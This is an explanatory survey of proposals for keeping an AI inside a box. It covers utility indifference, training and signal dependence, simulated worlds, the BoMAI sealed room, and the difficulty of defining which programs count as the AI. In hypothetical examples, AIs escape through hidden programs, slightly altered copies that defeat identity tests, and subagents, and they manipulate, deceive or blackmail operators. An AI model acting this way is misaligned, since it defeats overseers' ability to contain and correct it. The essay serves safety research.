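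An alternative to shutting down is to translate the old goal into the new ontology. This is the approach of de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He looks for a map, φ, that takes each state in the new description and gives the probability that it corresponds to each state in the old one. The AI can then score a new state *s* by averaging the old scores:

new utility of *s* = Σ φ(*t* | *s*) × *u*(*t*), summed over all old states *t*

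To choose φ, de Blanc also looks for a second map in the other direction. If both maps are good, the AI can translate a state into the other description, predict the result of an action there, translate the result back, and get nearly the same prediction as it would without translating. The two descriptions should also agree about what the AI will see. He measures disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and searches for the maps that make the total disagreement smallest.

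He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right and can see only whether it is at an end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best map from ten runs of his program was:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
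| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent's goal survives because the new right end corresponds to the old right end with near certainty. A box would do worse, because its edge is in the middle of the corridor, where the match between old and new positions is vague. Suppose the designers had told the agent to stay in the two left-hand positions and had set a penalty of 1,000 for leaving them. In the new description, the middle position is about half inside the box, so standing there carries a penalty of about 500. The agent would go there for anything worth 600, though the designers never meant to halve the penalty.

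De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones. He says designers could avoid translation by defining the goal in terms of the AI's own inputs, such as a reward signal, because these stay the same when its theories change. He finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world rather than the signal, and the AI may try to manipulate the signal.

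### Training it to stay

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also consider training, which could spare designers some of these definitions. In one method, the operators broadcast a signal inside the box, and the AI's software stays inert without it. The signal's range then defines the box, so the AI needs no concept of walls or coordinates.

The strength of the radio signal determines where that region ends. In open space, radio power falls with the square of the distance, so a signal that is just strong enough five metres from the transmitter has only 1% of the necessary power at fifty metres. A relay could extend the region as easily as more lead could extend the box. If a separate program checks for the signal and stops the AI when there is none, that program is an external barrier. The method is internal only if dependence on the signal is part of how the AI itself works.

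In that case, the designers rely on the dependence holding in situations they never tested. Even if they switched the signal off ten thousand times and the AI went inert every time, these trials wouldn't show whether it would accept a recording of the signal, whether it would still need the signal after rewriting part of its code, or whether a program it wrote for another machine would need the signal.

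The other method is to punish the AI in training whenever it goes out of bounds. This uses examples of leaving instead of a definition, since trainers who can't define leaving exactly can still recognise many cases of it, such as logging into another computer or copying a file to a network drive.

The AI then has to generalise from these cases. If the engineers punish the bulldozer AI for using other computers, it may learn to avoid all other computers, only network connections, or only actions the trainers can see. All three lessons fit the examples. But suppose the AI considers putting a program of its own in the bulldozer's control unit. The first lesson would rule this out because the control unit is another computer. The second would allow it because no network is involved, and the third would allow it if the trainers wouldn't notice. This training also requires the AI to stray, and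 the trainers can punish only the departures that they detect and can undo.

### Calculated indifference

Rules and training both try to make the AI want to stay. Calculated indifference, also called utility indifference, has a more modest aim: the AI doesn't care whether a chosen event happens. Armstrong proposed it in 2010 with the example of an AI wired to explosives. A quantum measurement, *X*, comes out as 0 or 1, and the explosives destroy the AI if it comes out as 1. The designers set up the device so that 1 is almost certain. An ordinary AI would try to disarm it, so they change the AI's utility function, *u*, to

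*U* = *u* if *X* = 0
*U* = *u* + E(*u* | *X* = 0) − E(*u* | *X* = 1) if *X* = 1

where E(*u* | *X* = 0) is the utility the AI can expect if the measurement comes out as 0. The correction makes the two outcomes equally good on average.

Suppose the bulldozer AI expects to move 320 cubic metres of earth if it survives and none if it doesn't. The correction adds 320 to every outcome in which the explosives go off. If they go off with probability *p*, the AI's expected utility is (1 − *p*) × 320 + *p* × (0 + 320), which is 320 whatever *p* is. The AI gains nothing by disarming the explosives, so it leaves them alone if disarming them takes any effort. The designers can make this change without understanding *u*, as long as they can alter it.

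A commenter on *AI indifference through utility manipulation* worked out that such an AI acts as if it were certain that the measurement would come out as 0, so the explosives can't deter it. When it considers breaking into a thousand computers, it compares 350 with 320, as it would if there were no explosives, and makes the attempt. The explosives then almost certainly destroy it. Another reader suggested deterring the AI with a second, independent set of explosives to which it isn't indifferent, but it would have every reason to disarm that set. In Armstrong's example, the explosives contain the AI, and its goal only keeps it from interfering with them.

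Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, use the term "effective disbelief" for acting as if something could never happen. They compare two gamblers. One is certain that a coin will land tails. The other is unsure, but receives a fixed sum if it lands heads, whatever he bets. The first will bet on tails at any odds, and so will the second, because his bets affect what he receives only if the coin lands tails.

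Designers can use effective disbelief to stop an oracle from caring who reads its answers. In the same discussion, Armstrong suggested sending each answer through a quantum process with a tiny chance of erasing it before anyone sees it, and using this to make the oracle indifferent to the consequences of its answers. Armstrong, in *AI safety*, a set of slides, gives a formula for an oracle that estimates an unknown quantity *V*. If it answers *M*, its score is

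2*MV* − *M*² if the answer is erased, and 0 if anyone reads it

If *V* is equally likely to be 300 or 340, its average is 320. An answer of 320 then has an expected score of 102,400, while 300 and 340 each have 102,000, so the oracle does best by giving its honest average. Hiding a message in the answer can't raise its score, because a message has an effect only if someone reads it, and the oracle is scored only when its answer is erased unread. To score it, the engineers still have to find out the true value in some of the erased cases without the oracle's help.

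### Events the AI could rig

Operators often want the AI's goal to depend on what people do. For example, they might want the bulldozer AI to work until someone presses a stop button and then shut down, without hiding the button or pressing it itself. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event, such as the button press, riggable if the AI's choices can change its probability.

The robot gives wristbands to people it thinks are adults, and later serves drinks at the bar. Half the customers are adults, and judging by appearance is right two times in three. The robot loses one point each time it asks for identification. Humans check a random 1% of customers, and the robot loses one point for each mistake they find. At the bar, it gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without.

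Each goal works well alone, but together they lead the robot to give everyone a wristband. If a customer looks too young, there is a 2/3 chance that giving a wristband is a mistake, and a 1% chance that a human then catches the mistake. The robot therefore expects to lose 1/150 of a point at the door and gain 149/150 at the bar, for a total of about 0.99. If it refuses the customer a wristband, it expects 0.

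One solution is to replace the event with a hypothetical one that the robot can't affect. The bar reward then depends on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identification. Serving a young-looking customer is now worth 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so the robot refuses. But a hypothetical event gives people no real control. An AI that shuts down if someone would have pressed the button under other circumstances may ignore someone who actually presses it.

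Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a version that keeps real control. In the concert example, the bar reward depends only on customers whom a human checks at random. The robot can't tell in advance which customers will be checked, so it has to treat everyone properly.

Indifference has two further weaknesses. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) finds that a simple version, in which the AI receives a reward for shutting down, doesn't make the AI build the same shutdown behaviour into its subagents. And if the reward exactly offsets what the AI loses by shutting down, its options tie, so its goal often doesn't determine which it will choose.

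*Human Control* (2023) describes an AI that can manipulate its operator before the operator decides whether to request a shutdown. Under utility indifference, the AI obeys every instruction, but it manipulates the operator first because doing so increases its reward if the operator lets it continue. In the example, the result is worth −1/4 to the operator, which is no better than an AI that shuts down.

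### A room with no outside

An AI might have no reason to leave if its goal concerned nothing outside the box. In his post *AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer!*, Armstrong proposes a goal about a room that exists only as a detailed mathematical model. The room contains a simulated person with cancer, surgical tools, chemicals and a month's food. The AI's preferences concern only what happens in this model, which includes no outside world. The AI finds a series of commands that leaves the simulated patient alive and free of cancer. People then study the commands and try to adapt the cure to real patients.

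Armstrong expects the AI to begin by killing the patient, using some gap in the definition of "alive and not having cancer". The designers would correct the definition and run the model again. A mistake in this definition only requires another run, whereas a mistake in defining "outside" in a location rule might let the AI escape. This room also avoids ontology change, because the designers supply the AI's only ontology along with the room. The designers could give the bulldozer AI a simulated field to dig in, and breaking into a real computer centre wouldn't move any of the simulated earth.

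The commenters argued about whether this would keep the AI's attention inside the model. One pointed out that real people give the simulated patients cancer, so the surest cure would be to take over the real world and stop them. Armstrong proposed defining the goal entirely in terms of the model and resetting the AI after each episode. The critic replied that the AI still has a reason to care about reality as long as reality can change the model. He compared it to an AI that tries to win an online game by researching its opponents' private lives so that it can upset them through the chat.

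Another commenter thought this misunderstood the design. An AI playing an online game learns about a world from data, but here the designers give the AI a fixed model and have it search for a plan, as it might search for the shortest path through a maze. It doesn't believe in an outside world. The critic objected that an AI unable to update its model couldn't invent anything. That seems too strong, because if the model contains the laws of physics and a workshop, the AI can design a drug or a machine that nobody has thought of, though it can't discover that the model is wrong. Another commenter noted that a guarantee would require proving that no model the AI forms ever represents more than the room, which may be as hard as any other kind of boxing.

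Armstrong's slides give the AI a second goal for the case where it finds out that there is more:

*U* = *u* × *I*(*W*) + *s* × *I*(*W*′)

Here *W* is the virtual world, and *W*′ is that world with something added. *I*(*W*) is 1 if the AI is in *W* and 0 otherwise, and likewise for *I*(*W*′). The AI pursues *u* while the virtual world is all there is, but pursues *s*, which favours shutting down, if the world turns out to be larger. This resembles the earlier rule about shutting down when the ontology changes, but the designers wrote *W* themselves, so they have a better chance of specifying what counts as a change.

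The proposal depends on a very good model. For medicine, it would need a simulation of a whole human, including the brain, and Armstrong regards using a worse model as an unsolved problem. Commenters objected that a simulated patient might be conscious, which he admitted he hadn't considered. Problems that people can state completely, such as proving a theorem, avoid both difficulties. He also warns that good behaviour in the virtual world is no reason to let the AI act in the real one.

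### Boxed myopic AI

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes boxed myopic AI, or BoMAI, which does interact with the real world but stops receiving rewards when anyone leaves the room. BoMAI learns by reinforcement, meaning that it chooses actions to obtain a numerical reward. An ordinary reinforcement learner has a reason to take over the world, because it could then give itself the highest reward forever. De Blanc was worried about this manipulation.

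The computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode is a fixed number of these exchanges. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and every remaining reward is 0. The next episode starts only after an operator has returned and locked the door.

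In each episode, BoMAI does the following:

1. It considers a huge collection of world-models, which are programs that predict its observations and rewards from its actions. Each has a weight that reflects how plausible it is, and BoMAI updates the weights from its experience.
2. It picks the model with the highest weight.
3. It decides at random whether to explore. The probability is higher the more it expects to learn.
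4. If it explores, a human mentor chooses every action in the episode.
5. Otherwise, it chooses the actions that the model predicts will bring the most reward in the current episode, ignoring all later ones.

Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI needs the mentor less and less. On average, the amount BoMAI learns in an episode is at least the probability of exploring multiplied by the amount it would learn by exploring. This product is proportional to the square of the probability. BoMAI has only a finite amount to learn, so the sum of these squares over all episodes must be finite, and the probability falls towards zero. They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

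Suppose BoMAI is designing bulldozers, has ten exchanges left and expects a reward of 0.8 for each, or 8 in total. It could persuade the operator to run a program that would seize a thousand computers. But the operator would have to open the door to do that, and BoMAI would then receive nothing for the remaining exchanges. The thousand computers might produce a far better design next week, but BoMAI doesn't count next week's rewards when choosing what to do now.

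This is why BoMAI doesn't need a definition of itself. A rule about an AI's location has to specify whether the program is a copy of the AI, a subagent or only a tool. BoMAI's designers can leave that question open, because all three would act outside the room and none could earn BoMAI any reward before the episode ended. BoMAI also doesn't need a concept of "the box" or of a limited effect on the world, though the engineers have to understand the walls well enough to build them.

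Cohen and colleagues show the same thing in a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. No path leads from BoMAI's actions through the outside world to a reward in the same episode. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) states the general principle that an AI is indifferent to anything that has no path to the AI's reward in its planning model.

### The theorem and its assumption

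The diagram shows how the world really is, but BoMAI acts on the model it has learned, and the two might differ. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, BoMAI models its reward as the number stored in the computer's memory rather than the number the operator typed. It could then try to trick the operator into starting some process outside that later tampers with the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this model fits all of BoMAI's experience as well as the correct one does.

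Its designers therefore make it favour models in which the outside world does not change during an episode. Each model has unlimited memory for calculations between episodes but only ℓ cells of working memory during one. The designers multiply each model's starting weight by β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. With β = 1/2, a model that needs 20 more cells than another has its weight divided by an extra factor of about a million. If it was a thousand times more plausible on other grounds, it ends up about a thousand times less plausible.

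A model is benign if the rewards it predicts match some feature of the real world that doesn't depend on outside events caused by BoMAI's actions in that episode. The safety theorem is

lim(β → 0) P(from some episode onwards, every model BoMAI plans with is benign) = 1

So the designers can make the probability of eventual safety as close to 1 as they like by choosing a small enough β.

The proof depends on the Space Requirements Assumption, which holds that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model does. This is plausible because a model of the room and the changing world outside it should need more memory than a model of the room alone. As evidence, Cohen and colleagues compared programs that had learned to solve simple control problems. The smallest good program had 20 units in its widest layer for a problem with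 2 variables, and 1,600 for one with 24. But another problem with 24 variables needed only 400 units, and one with 3 needed only 8. Cohen and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and it doesn't test the case that matters, where one environment contains another.

The proof also assumes that "the state of the real world" is well defined and that nobody has tampered with the computer. Cohen and colleagues leave the definition of that state to metaphysics. The people checking the proof need that definition, but the AI doesn't.

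### Objections to the sealed room

The theorem guarantees an eventual result but doesn't establish when it will occur. For the period before then, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI should learn early that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make dangerous plans. A critic of an earlier version, which penalised computing time instead of memory, showed how weak a guarantee about the limit can be. A model could calculate its predictions in advance and store them in a table, so the penalty would have no effect for an enormous number of episodes. The published version penalises memory, so a model that stored such a table would incur a heavy penalty.

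BoMAI still has an incentive to influence the operator, who is in the room with it. It has a reason to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct, and if it can manipulate the operator into typing a reward of 1 every time, it will. One critic concluded that BoMAI would never solve a problem harder than manipulating the operator. Another asked what it would say if the operator described symptoms that needed emergency treatment and asked whether to get help. Answering "yes" would send the operator out of the room and end the rewards, so BoMAI would answer "no".

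Cohen and colleagues think such deception is tolerable because people can discover it and adjust the arrangement. They suggest that operators ask for a proposal in one episode and the best argument against it in the next. One of the designers also suggested having a second person in the room who could end the episode at any sign of manipulation. A critic was less confident because an idea designed to win over the operator might also spread outside and do lasting harm, even though BoMAI had no incentive to spread it.

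BoMAI could also blackmail the operator by threatening damage outside unless it received high rewards, and it would have no reason to call off the threat. Cohen and colleagues reply that BoMAI can affect the outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving.

All of this assumes that the room is sealed. If a signal could get out and bring back a reward before the door opened, power over the outside world would be useful to the AI again. Cohen and colleagues propose a glass chamber inside two concrete ones, with a near-vacuum in each gap and a Faraday cage around the outside. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either gap rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation, with the operator inside. The researchers estimate that a government or a large company could afford to build it. The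 algorithm itself is impractical to run, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives.

A critic asked whether BoMAI, in episode 117, might arrange for other computers to run episode 117 many times and give high rewards in most of the runs. If BoMAI couldn't tell which run it was in, it might then expect a high reward. One of the designers replied that the operator would have to leave the room to set up the other runs, so a model that counted their rewards would depend on outside events, like the models that the penalty is meant to exclude. Experience would also refute that model as soon as two runs gave different rewards. BoMAI's designers have to keep it from adopting a model in which a copy's reward counts as its own, though they don't have to tell it which programs are its copies.

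## Defining the AI and its copies

Designers who give an AI a rule such as "stay in this room" have to decide which programs count as copies of it, because the AI can't follow the rule without a definition of what must stay there. *Thinking inside the box* lists what a confined AI would have to count as itself: the machine it runs on, copies of its code, copies with small changes, other code that behaves similarly, and groups of subprograms that together behave as it would. BoMAI's designers did not have to decide which programs were copies of BoMAI.

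A definition of the AI that includes too little or too much can stop the rule from working. The bulldozer AI expects 320 cubic metres of earth if it stays on its own machine and 350 if it tries to take over a thousand computers, so its designers subtract 1,000 from every outcome in which the AI has used another computer. But if the AI sends out a search program that the definition doesn't count as the AI, the penalty doesn't apply, and the takeover is worth 350 again.

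If the definition is so broad that it covers a program another company already runs, every outcome carries the penalty, even if the AI does nothing. The penalty therefore doesn't affect the AI's choice. Staying is worth 320 − 1,000 = −680 and breaking in is worth 350 − 1,000 = −650, so the AI breaks in.

In everyday use, "the same AI" can mean several things. *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same* gives the example of a debate in which two AIs argue and a third judges. People often count three AIs, because training rewards each for something different. But the debaters have similar prompts, which suggests two AIs, and all three may share the same weights, which suggests one.

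### Hardware, code and small edits

The simplest definition of the AI is whatever runs on a particular machine. Air gaps and locked rooms rely on this definition, which suits them because they block whatever tries to cross. It works badly in an AI's goal, because a program that moves to another machine no longer counts as the AI.

Defining the AI by its code counts any bit-for-bit identical program as the AI, wherever it runs. A computer can easily check this, but changing a single bit is enough to evade the definition. A model with 405 billion weights of 16 bits each has 6.48 trillion bits, so 6.48 trillion possible files differ from it in exactly one bit. Most would behave almost exactly as it does, but none would count as the AI.

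Designers could allow for small changes by using edit distance, the smallest number of single-bit changes, insertions and deletions needed to turn one file into another. They might count a program as a copy if its edit distance from the AI is within 1% of the AI's length. But such a program could still behave very differently from the AI, since changing one instruction can make a program minimise what it used to maximise.

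A copy can also be far outside the limit and still behave identically to the original. The units in one layer of a neural network can swap places without affecting the output, as long as their connections move with them, but reordering them moves nearly every weight to a different place in the file. A layer of 1,000 units has about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ possible orders, all of which compute the same thing.

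The limit also needs a starting point. If each version of the AI may differ by 1% from the one before, a hundred or so steps can lead to an entirely different program that still counts as the AI. If the designers always measure from the original, an AI that keeps learning will eventually fall outside the definition, and the rule will no longer cover it. Ziesche and Yampolskiy compare deciding whether two AIs at different times are the same to the problem of personal identity, on which philosophers have never agreed.

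### Sameness of behaviour and Rice's theorem

A definition by behaviour ignores the code and counts a program as the AI if its output matches the AI's for every input. A copy with its units reordered would still count, but no program can apply this definition correctly in every case. This follows from Rice's theorem, which is also used to argue that nobody can build a perfect detector of harm. The theorem states that if a property depends only on what a program does, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

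The proof for the property "behaves like the bulldozer AI" works like the earlier one about harm. Suppose that a program called Same could always determine whether a given program gives the bulldozer AI's answer to every input. Take any program *T* and any input *I*, and write a new program, *Q*, that first runs *T* on *I*. If *T* stops, *Q* passes its own input to a copy of the bulldozer AI and returns the answer, so it behaves like the AI. If *T* runs forever, *Q* never returns an answer. Running Same on *Q* would therefore determine whether *T* stops on *I*. This would solve the halting problem, so Same cannot exist.

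The proof uses only the fact that the bulldozer AI has the property and a program that never answers lacks it. If that program has the property instead, the same steps work for the opposite property.

As with harm, people can still prove things about particular programs, such as that reordering a layer changes nothing. Proving that two programs differ can be even easier, because one input that gets different answers is enough. The AI can therefore easily escape the definition by giving its copy a different answer to one question that nobody will ever ask, which makes the copy provably not the AI.

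The question is decidable for bounded programs. If every program must answer within a million steps and no input is longer than one kilobyte (8,192 bits), a checker can try every input and compare the answers. But there are about 10²⁴⁶⁶ inputs of the full length alone. Nobody knows a method that avoids such a search in every case, and most computer scientists doubt one exists.

Designers can settle for similar behaviour on a limited set of inputs. They might send a program 500 requests for bulldozer designs and count it as the AI if at least 95% of its answers match. A program that disagrees with the AI on a fifth of all requests will almost certainly fail this test, unless someone designed it to fool the test. But if the AI knows the 500 requests, it can write a copy that gets those wrong and answers everything else as before. Keeping the requests secret doesn't solve the problem, because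 the designers still have to define a match. If the text must be identical, a copy can avoid matching by adding a full stop to every design. If the designs only have to be equally good, any competent bulldozer designer counts as the AI.

These tests also miss groups of programs that together do the AI's work, even though none of them behaves like the AI on its own. For example, one program might propose blades, another calculate their strength and a third pick the best. The designers could test groups as well as single programs, but 1,000 programs on a network form about 10³⁰¹ possible groups, too many to test them all.

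### Descent from the AI's actions

Designers could instead define the AI by origin, so that any program or person doing work that the AI's actions set in motion counts as part of it. Reordering, splitting or rewriting itself would no longer help the AI escape, because the result would still come from its own actions. This definition comes closest to the purpose of a rule against leaving the box.

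But an AI's actions influence many people and systems, including the engineer who reads a design, the driver of the finished bulldozer and any later AI that learns from text about it. If all of these count as the AI leaving its box, delivering any design incurs the penalty, and the AI does better by delivering nothing. The definition also misses copies the AI had no part in making, such as an engineer's backup. And work counts as "set in motion" only if it would not have happened otherwise, so the designers need a baseline, as they would for measuring the AI's effects.

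The law can trace actions to people instead. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) observe that AIs can copy themselves, split and merge, which makes it hard to establish which AI caused a given harm. They think the law needs two kinds of identification, one of which, "thin" identification, ties every action by an AI to a human principal. A court could then hold someone responsible without deciding whether two programs were the same AI, but the AI itself would still have no rule for which programs to keep contained.

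### Five cases

The differences between the definitions are easier to see when they are applied to the same five cases. An engineer puts an exact copy of the bulldozer AI on a second machine. Another team fine-tunes a copy (trains it further) to design better blades. A rival company trains a new model on the AI's published designs. A company that has never heard of the AI writes a program that happens to give the same answers. Finally, the AI uses a covering note to persuade an engineer to continue its search by hand.

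Suppose the designers want to count every case except the independent program, which the AI had nothing to do with. Others might decide differently, particularly about the rival's model.

| Definition | Exact copy | Fine-tuned copy | Model trained on its outputs | Independent program | Persuaded engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same hardware | no (too little) | no (too little) | no (too little) | no | no (too little) |
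| Same code | yes | no (too little) | no (too little) | no | no (too little) |
| Code within an edit distance | yes | yes, if the limit is generous | no (too little) | no | no (too little) |
| Same behaviour on every input | yes | no (too little) | no (too little) | yes (too much) | no (too little) |
| Similar behaviour on test inputs | yes | yes, if it changed little | yes, if it learned well | yes (too much) | no (too little) |
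| Descent from the AI's actions | no (too little) | no (too little) | yes | no | yes |

No definition gets all five right on its own. A rule that counts anything either within the edit distance or descended from the AI's actions gets all five right, but it still counts the bulldozer drivers. It would also miss a copy that someone else had made and reordered.

### An agent inside its own world

All of these definitions, except perhaps the one based on descent, treat the AI as a separate object with inputs and outputs. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) ask what an agent is when it is part of the world it acts on. They compare a person playing a video game with a robot in a room. The player is outside the game, sees it only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. The robot is not cleanly separated from its environment in this way. It is smaller than its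 environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around it.

An environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of it. If two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, they will make the same choice. Demski and Garrabrant point out that each robot might think it controls both robots or only one, depending on where it draws the boundary around "yourself". A boxed AI with an unboxed copy faces the same question. If it regards itself as choosing for both, its choice also has effects outside the box that bypass the box's approved channels.

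The standard mathematical model of an ideal agent, AIXI, can't represent an environment that contains a copy of itself. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised, considers every environment that a program could compute and gives more weight to simpler ones. But no program can compute AIXI itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing a second AIXI is therefore not among those the first one considers, so the theorems about how well AIXI learns don't apply there.

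An agent that knows its own code also has trouble working out what would happen if it acted differently. Suppose an AI is certain that it will stay in its box. To find the value of leaving, it needs the probability of each result if it leaves, which is

P(result | leave) = P(result and leave) / P(leave) = 0/0

Demski and Garrabrant describe a stranger failure, in which an agent that wants money takes $5 when it could take $10. The agent takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that taking the $5 is better. Consider the sentence "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing." If the agent found a proof of this sentence, it would take the $5. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. So a proof of the sentence would make it true. According to Löb's theorem, a system that can prove that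 a proof of a sentence would make it true can also prove the sentence. With enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

An AI that stayed in its box unless it found a proof that leaving was better could reach the wrong answer in the same way, however large the penalty for leaving. Embedded agency is a set of open problems, so designers can't take a definition from it to put into a rule. Those problems also suggest that an AI may fail to apply a rule about itself even if the definition is good.

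### Agents that the world computes

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, put the whole agent inside the environment. Earlier models let the agent think on a computer of its own, outside the world. Here the environment runs the agent's code, limits its memory and can change or destroy it. The value of a history is

*V*(history) = Σ ρ(π | history) × [γ × *u*(history, π) + *V*(history, π)], summed over all possible next states π

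Here π is the agent's state at the next step, ρ is the probability that the environment produces it, *u* is the utility of the history so far, and γ is the weight given to that step. The programmers choose only the agent's first program, whose length is limited. The best program is the one that leads to the highest value.

Orseau and Ring imagine an agent in Conway's Game of Life as a square of cells. One pattern within it is its "heart", and the agent gets 1 for every step on which the heart survives. Suppose each step has half the weight of the one before, starting at 1/2. A program that gives the heart a 0.9 chance of surviving each step has a value of 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. With a 0.8 chance, the value falls to about 0.67. Moving patterns can enter the square and destroy the heart, so a good program has to detect and avoid them.

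The equation doesn't define the agent's boundary. The heart may drift away from its original cells, and Orseau and Ring note that the boundary between agent and environment may quickly blur or disappear. After the first step, π may be just the part of the world that the utility function evaluates, which can be the whole world. They leave open whether the first program, the utility function or the weighting of the future determines the agent's identity. A containment rule has to settle this because later versions don't count as the agent if the first program defines it, but every subagent with the same goal does if the utility function defines it.

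*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that the framework gives no way to calculate ρ, because it assumes nothing about how the agent observes the world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that the framework seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but doubts that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

Treating later versions of an AI as ordinary parts of the world also causes problems. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) introduces work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on self-modifying AIs of this kind. They show that, in one model based on formal logic, a simple approach lets an agent put off an important task forever. For example, the bulldozer AI might decide every day that tomorrow's version will deliver the design.

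### Cartesian frames

A different approach starts from what an agent can do. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a frame as a set of acts for the agent, a set of states for the environment, and a function that gives the outcome of each combination. For the bulldozer AI, one frame might be:

| | Engineers inspect the file | Engineers don't inspect it |
|---|---|---|
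| AI sends a plain design | nothing gets out | nothing gets out |
| AI hides a program in the design | nothing gets out | the program gets out |

An agent can ensure an outcome if one of its acts produces it whatever the environment does, and can prevent an outcome if one of its acts always rules it out. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) uses these ideas to describe what an optimiser can bring about. In this frame, the AI can prevent an escape but can't ensure one. External containment also requires that no cell contain an escape. The engineers can meet this requirement by always inspecting the file, which removes the right-hand column. Internal containment leaves that column in place and relies on the AI choosing the top row.

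The outcomes need to be detailed enough to show the escape. If they recorded only which bulldozer the engineers built, both rows would be identical, and Garrabrant and colleagues treat acts with identical outcomes as the same act. No rule written in those terms could then forbid the escape.

Cartesian frames can also describe agents made up of other agents. A company can be one agent, with its sales department as a subagent and an assistant in that department as a subagent of both. Garrabrant and colleagues also treat an agent that has made a promise, and so has fewer options, as a subagent of the agent it was before. An AI that had bound itself to stay in its box would be a subagent of its earlier self.

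A rule could use frames to state what the AI must not be able to do, but somebody must first divide the world into agent and environment. If an outside copy counts as part of the environment, its behaviour is one of the AI's circumstances. If it counts as part of the agent, the AI has more acts to choose from and can bring about more. The mathematics works for both divisions and gives no reason to prefer either.

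### Markov blankets

Another proposal looks for the boundary in the statistics of a system. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so that anyone who knows the blanket learns nothing more about the inside from studying the outside:

P(inside | blanket, outside) = P(inside | blanket)

*«Boundaries», Part 3a* defines the boundary of a living system as roughly this kind of blanket, with inward and outward directions of influence. The definition is intended for use in AI safety.

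For a boxed AI, the blanket should consist of the approved channels. Suppose its machine holds a random bit, and the screen shows nothing. An observer who sees only the screen has a 50% chance of guessing the bit. If the machine gives off a radio signal that reveals the bit, an observer with a receiver guesses correctly every time, so the screen and keyboard are not a complete blanket. The test could detect a side channel nobody had thought of, if somebody measures the right part of the outside.

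Finding the AI is harder, because the processor, the computer and the room around it all have Markov blankets. *Understanding agency through Markov blankets* adds that a rock also has fairly clear boundaries, but nobody would sensibly call it an agent. A comment on *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* explains that to choose the variables that form the blanket, an observer has to know where the agent will be at each moment, and so must already have found it. The commenter accepts this argument but still thinks that agents' boundaries are basically Markov blankets, once something else has determined where to look.

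A containment rule also needs a concept of crossing a boundary. In *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, Demski says he knows of no framework, including Cartesian frames, that captures "trying not to violate another agent's boundary", though he sees no reason one couldn't exist. He has since withdrawn his objection to Markov blankets. Even a perfect blanket would describe only one system. A copy on another machine has its own blanket, and comparing the two blankets doesn't establish whether they enclose the same AI.

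### A causal test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition of an agent that people can test by experiment. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy, or way of choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. A rock that blocks a pipe reduces the flow of water, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

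In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. Ice makes it slip the wrong way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse's chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it goes right and 0.3 if it goes left. The experimenters then move the cheese to the left with probability 0.9 and give the mouse time to learn. If it now goes left, it has adapted to the change.

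Kenton and colleagues cut causal links to find out what the mouse wants. If finding the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse is, the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice, so it cares about its position only as a means of getting the cheese. They use such tests to sort the variables into decisions, goals and everything else, and treat decisions that serve the same goal as belonging to one agent. They prove that the method gives the right answer under five assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally.

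This method comes close to defining the AI, because it would count a subagent as part of the AI if both adapted their choices to how much earth the bulldozer moved. But it would also count an independent program with the same goal, or an engineer who cared only about moving earth. It can also split a single program into more than one agent. In a common design for reinforcement learning, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" estimates how good they are. The two parts have different goals, so the method finds two agents, although it finds only one if the system is described with fewer variables.

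A trained AI with fixed weights may not count as an agent. It won't adapt if its actions start having different effects, so Kenton and colleagues generally classify the training process as an agent but not the policy it produces. A thermostat doesn't adapt either, but its designers would have built it differently if its actions had different effects. Designers of a containment scheme therefore have to include the process that created the AI in their definition of the AI, though that process is no longer running when the AI is in its box.

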